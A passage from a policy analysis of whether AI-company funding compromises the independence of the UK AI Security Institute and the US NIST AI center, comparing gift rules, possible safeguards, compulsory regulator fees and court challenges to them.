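Most public criticism of AISI's independence concerns its reliance on the companies' goodwill rather than their grants. City AM was an exception, reporting when the Alignment Project opened that the heavy reliance on corporate partners raised questions about independence. In the same article, Hogarth defended the project by arguing that alignment research is "a global public good" and needs international collaboration. That is a good reason to look for partners, but it doesn't explain why they should include companies that AISI tests.

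The House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade took up the access problem in November 2026. It praised AISI's expertise but found that the institute's work depends on voluntary cooperation, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee also heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to models, and it wants a separate regulator with legal powers. Burnham has since asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, so for now they still decide whether to cooperate.

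Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, has raised a broader worry about the government's closeness to large technology companies. In March 2026 she asked Narayan to confirm that Britain doesn't treat them as sovereign states. He answered that they are private companies that must obey British law, according to Computer Weekly's *Science, Innovation and Technology committee chair questions UK's tech sovereignty approach* (2026). She replied that his letter contained no coherent strategy for technological independence.

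Defenders of AISI point to its public funding. A Mint columnist wrote that it has no commercial conflicts of interest and that many of its staff took a pay cut to join. The point about salaries is fair, but AISI also runs a grant program with money from two companies whose models it tests. Sunak told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that democratic institutions should do the marking. His argument is good, but he is less persuasive because he advises Anthropic.

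The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* defends the US center as a source of rigorous evaluations that both industry and government trust, despite its precarious funding. Caroline Siegel Singh of the federation told the Associated Press (AP) that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would set policy in the public's interest. Others told the AP that closer ties to the White House could bring the center more attention and money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more support.

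### Records that could settle the question

A full list of AISI's tests would help most. For each test, it would need to name the model and its developer, and give the dates when AISI finished testing, told the developer the results and, if it did so, published them. Researchers could then check whether AISI publishes less about its backers' models, or takes longer to publish it.

It would take many tests to be sure whether AISI treats its backers differently when deciding what to publish. Suppose it published nine of ten reports on other companies' models and six of ten on its backers' models. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time even if AISI treated all companies alike. With 40 reports in each group and the same percentages, that would happen well under 1% of the time.

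If AISI sends a developer a draft, comparing it with the developer's comments and the final text would show whether the company had changed any wording, and whether the changes corrected errors or weakened conclusions. The access agreements would show what each company promised and whether it could ask for a delay. A log of requests would show which models AISI asked for, when it received them and how long it had to test them.

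E-mails would be the best evidence of whether co-funding has changed the research agenda, as they were in the alcohol trial. The most useful would be those between AISI and OpenAI before February 2026 and any in which AISI's staff discussed how a backer might react to a project. The government might have to withhold security details and trade secrets from some of these records, but the dates of tests and reports should rarely reveal either.

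## Which rules limit private money in public bodies, and what else could protect independence?

American and British rules allow government bodies to accept money from companies whose products they test. The rules mainly protect legislatures' control of public spending and do much less to stop donors from influencing research. The institutes would have to add most of the missing safeguards themselves, or lawmakers would have to replace gifts with compulsory fees.

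### American law on gifts

Congress sets each agency's budget, and an agency can't add to it from outside sources unless a law allows it. Under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, officials who receive money for the government must normally pay it into the Treasury. If a company sent the US Center a cheque for $1 million and no exception applied, the money would go into the government's general account rather than the Center's budget. The Antideficiency Act also stops agencies from accepting most kinds of unpaid work, and a criminal statute generally bars outsiders from topping up a federal employee's salary.

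NIST has exceptions, however. The secretary of commerce may accept gifts that help the department's work. Gifts of money go into a separate Treasury fund that the secretary controls, and the department must follow the donor's terms as nearly as possible. NIST's own statute also allows it to take cash donations and equipment from industry. (The consortium works under the separate law on CRADAs.)

Neither gift power excludes donors whose products NIST tests. For example, OpenAI could in principle give NIST $5 million, half of what the US Center received in fiscal year 2026, on condition that NIST spend it on testing AI for cyber risks. NIST could refuse, and its ethics lawyers might advise it to, but the gift laws wouldn't require it to. There seems to be no public record of such a gift.

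### The proposed NIST foundation

A bill in Congress, the Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act, would give donors another route by creating a non-profit Foundation for Standards and Metrology to support NIST's work. The foundation could accept private gifts and use its money for studies, benchmarks and other work, according to PolicyRisk's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act*. The Quantum Insider's *EPIC Act Reintroduced to Establish NIST Foundation for Standards and Metrology* lists helping NIST with recruitment and training among the foundation's purposes.

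The bill has made little progress. Representatives Haley Stevens, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an earlier version on 7 June 2024. The House science committee approved it six days later, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 8673, the EPIC Act* (2024), but it didn't become law. Supporters have since reintroduced it in both chambers, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to foster public-private partnerships for NIST reintroduced in House, Senate*. PolicyRisk lists the House version as "Introduced", the first stage. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

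Stevens argued in 2024 that recent budgets "have not fully funded" NIST's work, according to MeriTalk's *House Bill to Establish Foundation to Support NIST Partnerships*. That is a fair reason to look for other money, but if the foundation raised $20 million a year, members of Congress who wanted to cut spending could cite it as a reason to give NIST less. NIST would then depend on donors for work that taxpayers used to fund. Obernolte's other bill, which Roll Call reported on in June, would authorise public funding for the US Center instead.

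Other federal science agencies already have foundations. House Science Committee Democrats' *The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* (2024) names the National Institutes of Health (NIH) as one example. However, NIH's foundation handled the money for both the alcohol trial and the football league's brain research, and it didn't enforce the rule meant to keep the league from choosing researchers. The Quantum Insider describes the NIST foundation as having "built-in oversight". To prevent similar failures, that oversight would have to cover donors' contacts with officials as well as the accounts.

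### British rules on gifts and sponsorship

In Britain, the main rules are in guidance to departments. The Treasury's manual, *Managing Public Money*, treats donations and sponsorship as gifts. Public bodies should keep a register of the gifts they receive, with each gift's estimated value and what happened to it. They don't have to mention these gifts in their published accounts unless they, their parent department or the Treasury think Parliament should know. A department could therefore record a £5 million donation correctly without making it easy for the public to find.

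The Cabinet Office has stricter guidance on sponsorship, in which a company pays in cash or in kind to associate itself publicly with a government activity. Under this guidance, departments should disclose any sponsorship worth more than £5,000 in their annual reports and avoid deals that might suggest they favour the sponsor.

OpenAI's £5.6 million grant to the Alignment Project is over a thousand times that threshold, but it isn't clear that either set of guidance covers it. A donation for research isn't necessarily sponsorship, even if the donor's name appears on the project's website. And if Renaissance Philanthropy holds the money and pays the researchers' universities itself, DSIT may have received nothing to put in its register, though AISI's staff would still have run the competition that determined where the money went.

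Because AISI is part of DSIT, anyone can use the Freedom of Information Act to ask for its agreements with backers, although DSIT may withhold trade secrets and some other confidential material. The AI Biosecurity Lab may be harder to examine. The government's announcement, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes the lab as an independent non-profit with "sufficient autonomy" to move as fast as a company. The Act and the Treasury's manual might not apply to the lab directly, depending on who owns it and how the government classifies it. Ministers could instead require disclosure as a condition of their £100 million.

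### Safeguards a program could add

Under blind pooling, companies would pay into a single fund before applications opened, and an administrator would hide their names and contributions from the reviewers until the awards were final. The donors wouldn't know which projects their money had paid for. A program would lose some donations, because companies like to announce their gifts. People would probably guess the names anyway, because AI safety is a small field. Model credits can't go into the pool, since Anthropic's credits work only on Anthropic's models.

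A simpler option would be to ban funders from scoring applications, which the Alignment Project's first-round rules allowed them to do. A program would lose some expert reviewers and might also lose a national funder such as CIFAR, which gave all four of its grants to Canadian researchers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could avoid most of these losses by applying the ban only to firms it tests. The ban would also need to cover contract terms, because AISI told for-profit applicants that they would face additional terms based on the funding partners' requirements.

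But a company can influence research without scoring anything if it can choose which programs to support. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how tobacco companies promoted research on the link between asbestos and lung cancer. The link was real and worth studying, but the research also drew attention away from cigarettes.

Recusal deals with individuals. An adviser who works for a backer, owns its shares or founded an applicant would declare the tie and leave the room during the relevant decision. The program loses little advice this way if few people have ties, but in AI many do. Abdalla and Abdalla found big-company funding among 52% of the computer science professors they could check. If a program picked ten of those professors at random, there would be less than a one in a thousand chance that none had taken such money. The program would have to let some of them advise on everything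 except their own funders, and a recused adviser could still speak to colleagues outside the meeting.

A cap would limit any one company's share of a program's funding. OpenAI gave about 21% of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Under a 10% cap, with the other contributions unchanged, it could have given about £2.4 million. The project would have lost £3.2 million, enough for about seven average-sized grants.

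Per-donor caps also work badly when several donors want the same thing. If the AI Biosecurity Lab set a limit of 20% per company, OpenAI and Anthropic could each give about £33 million in credits alongside the government's £100 million. Together they would supply 40% of the total. A cap on the combined contributions of all tested firms would be safer. The rules would also have to specify whether credits count at list price or at what they cost the company. Otherwise, a donor could choose whichever figure kept it under the limit.

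Commitments that a donor can't withdraw protect a program when it produces a result the donor dislikes. The donor could pay several years' funding in advance to an independent trustee, who would release it on a fixed schedule. Under that arrangement, the National Football League couldn't have withheld part of its pledge after NIH chose a researcher who had criticised the league. Companies might offer less on these terms, because they would be giving up cash they might need later. The program would also be stuck with a donor whose reputation collapsed. And the donor would regain its leverage as the last payment approached, because officials would start hoping for a renewal.

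A contract for model credits would have to guarantee a certain amount of use, access to new models as they appear, and enough notice for the lab to switch. A promise not to withdraw the credits isn't enough, because the company could still raise its prices or retire the model the lab relied on.

Publishing the agreements would let outsiders check for clauses like these. Lawyers would need time to remove trade secrets and security details, and some companies might refuse to sign. Outsiders would also see only what the parties put in the agreements, and in the alcohol trial the most damaging evidence was in e-mails.

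Guaranteed publication would give researchers the right to publish any findings after a fixed delay, such as 90 days, which would give companies time to fix dangerous flaws. An independent security official could extend the delay if the details would help an attacker. Some risk would remain, because attackers sometimes learn from a paper even with the dangerous parts removed. The right also would not help researchers who had never received a grant.

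NIST warns that it "will take appropriate action" against consortium members whose public statements go beyond its approved text. It could keep its ban on implied endorsements while allowing members to report pressure from a company or an official.

### Compulsory fees

A company that is legally required to pay can't threaten to stop because it dislikes a report. Britain and the European Union already charge large online platforms for the cost of supervising them.

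Britain's Online Safety Act makes platforms pay for the work that Ofcom, the communications regulator, does under the Act. Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) explains that every liable company pays the same percentage of its worldwide revenue from regulated services, set so that the fees cover Ofcom's costs. A company is liable if this revenue reaches £250 million a year, unless its revenue from British users is under £10 million. Over 40 providers notified Ofcom for the first year, and Ofcom sent the first invoices in October 2026.

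Ofcom told companies to plan for a fee of 0.02% to 0.03% of qualifying revenue, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*. At 0.025%, a company with £10 billion in qualifying revenue would pay £2.5 million. Ofcom can't make a profit from the fees. If it collects too much or too little, it takes the difference into account the following year. The system is meant to cost taxpayers nothing, according to the UK government's *Guidance to the regulator about fees relating to the Online Safety Act*.

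Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises the largest online platforms and search engines and charges each provider based on how many people in the EU use its services each month. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year (European Commission, 2023).

The fees don't seem to have discouraged the Commission from enforcing the Act against the platforms that pay them. In 2025 it imposed its first fine under the Act and issued preliminary findings against platforms in seven cases. A donor might have stopped giving in response, but the Commission charged €54.8 million in fees that year and every provider paid on time, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

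Guaranteed income didn't prevent hiring delays. The Commission hired 80 people for this work in 2025, but later than planned, and spent €15.7 million less than expected on the tasks that fees cover. An AI institute funded by fees could also struggle to hire on time, especially if the companies it tested offered the same people higher salaries.

### The 2025 court ruling

Meta and TikTok took the Commission to court over their fees for 2023. The Commission had counted each platform's users mainly with data from two outside companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, according to the EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). The Commission had explained its method in an annex to each company's fee decision.

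On 10 September 2025 the court annulled the decisions. The method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament and national governments can block. The court found nothing wrong with the companies' obligation to pay. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), it left the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final so the Commission could correct its procedure. Both judgments were under appeal in March 2026, so the 12 months had not yet begun.

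The companies also argued that the method burdened profitable companies and spared loss-making rivals with many users, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. This happens because the fee is capped at 0.05% of profit, so a company with no profit pays nothing. A similar cap on AI fees would exempt any developer that was losing money, however dangerous its models were. Ofcom's formula avoids this problem by using revenue instead.

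### Pressure that compulsory fees leave in place

Companies that are required to pay a regulator's fees can still challenge them in court. Eleven cases over the EU fees were pending by March 2026. Google, Amazon and Stripchat were among the companies that had joined Meta and TikTok in court, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reported that Meta expected a fee of about €11 million for 2024. That is a small sum for Meta, but every case takes up the regulator's staff time.

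Meta is suing Ofcom too. Its lawyer argued that the rules leave "a handful of companies such as Meta" paying most of Ofcom's costs (News, *Meta challenges UK media regulator over fees, fines*, 2026). The case also affects fines, because Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of the same qualifying revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. If the fee is 0.025% of that revenue, a 10% fine would be 400 times as large. The High Court heard the case in October 2026 and had not ruled by the end of the month.

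An AI levy would fall on even fewer companies. If four developers shared AISI's £60 million core budget equally, each would pay £15 million a year. None could withdraw, but all four would have a reason to lobby for a smaller institute. Ministers would also keep considerable control. In Britain they decide which platforms pay fees, and Kendall (2025), in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, accepted the £250 million threshold that Ofcom had recommended. An industry can also ask for something in return for its fees. Drug companies, for example, got review deadlines from the US Food and Drug Administration.

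Fees wouldn't give AISI access to unreleased models either. Ofcom can legally demand information from the companies it regulates, and on 30 October 2026 the High Court upheld its demands for data from Meta, TikTok and X. The companies had argued that its requests were too broad and expensive, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety*. AISI's main weakness is that it has no such power. If Parliament made AI developers pay for AISI but didn't make them submit their models for testing, it would protect AISI's budget without fixing that weakness.

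### A fund outside government

Companies can also fund safety research outside government programs. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and it announced its AI Safety Fund that October. The fund began with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropic donors, including Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The non-profit Meridian Institute ran it at first, but the Forum seems to have taken over in 2025, after Meridian closed.

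No government testers depend on this fund, and people are unlikely to mistake it for a public program. If OpenAI had given its £5.6 million to the fund instead of the Alignment Project, AISI would have had no reason to be grateful for the money. But AISI would have had no say in how it was spent, and the companies' own association would have been closer to the spending decisions. The public couldn't have used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the fund about those decisions.

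So moving company money out of government protects the testers better than it protects the research. A public program with strict rules is probably better for the research. Neither AISI nor NIST has published such rules for its program.

### How the three programs compare

In the table, "present" means public documents show that the program has the safeguard, "absent" means they show that it doesn't, and "undisclosed" means they don't show either. The Alignment Project's entries describe its first round. The AI Biosecurity Lab was announced only in October 2026, so its founders still have time to fill the gaps.

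| Safeguard | Alignment Project | NIST consortium | AI Biosecurity Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of contributors published | Present | Present for the 2024 members | Present |
| Value of contributions published | Absent for most backers | Absent | Present for OpenAI and Anthropic only |
| Blind pooling | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Contributors kept out of choosing or shaping the work | Absent: funders could score proposals | Absent: members help to draft guidance | Undisclosed |
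| Detailed recusal rules | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Cap on one company's share | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Multi-year commitments that can't be withdrawn | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Signed agreements with contributors published | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Guaranteed publication of results | Absent: AISI decides on restrictions case by case | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
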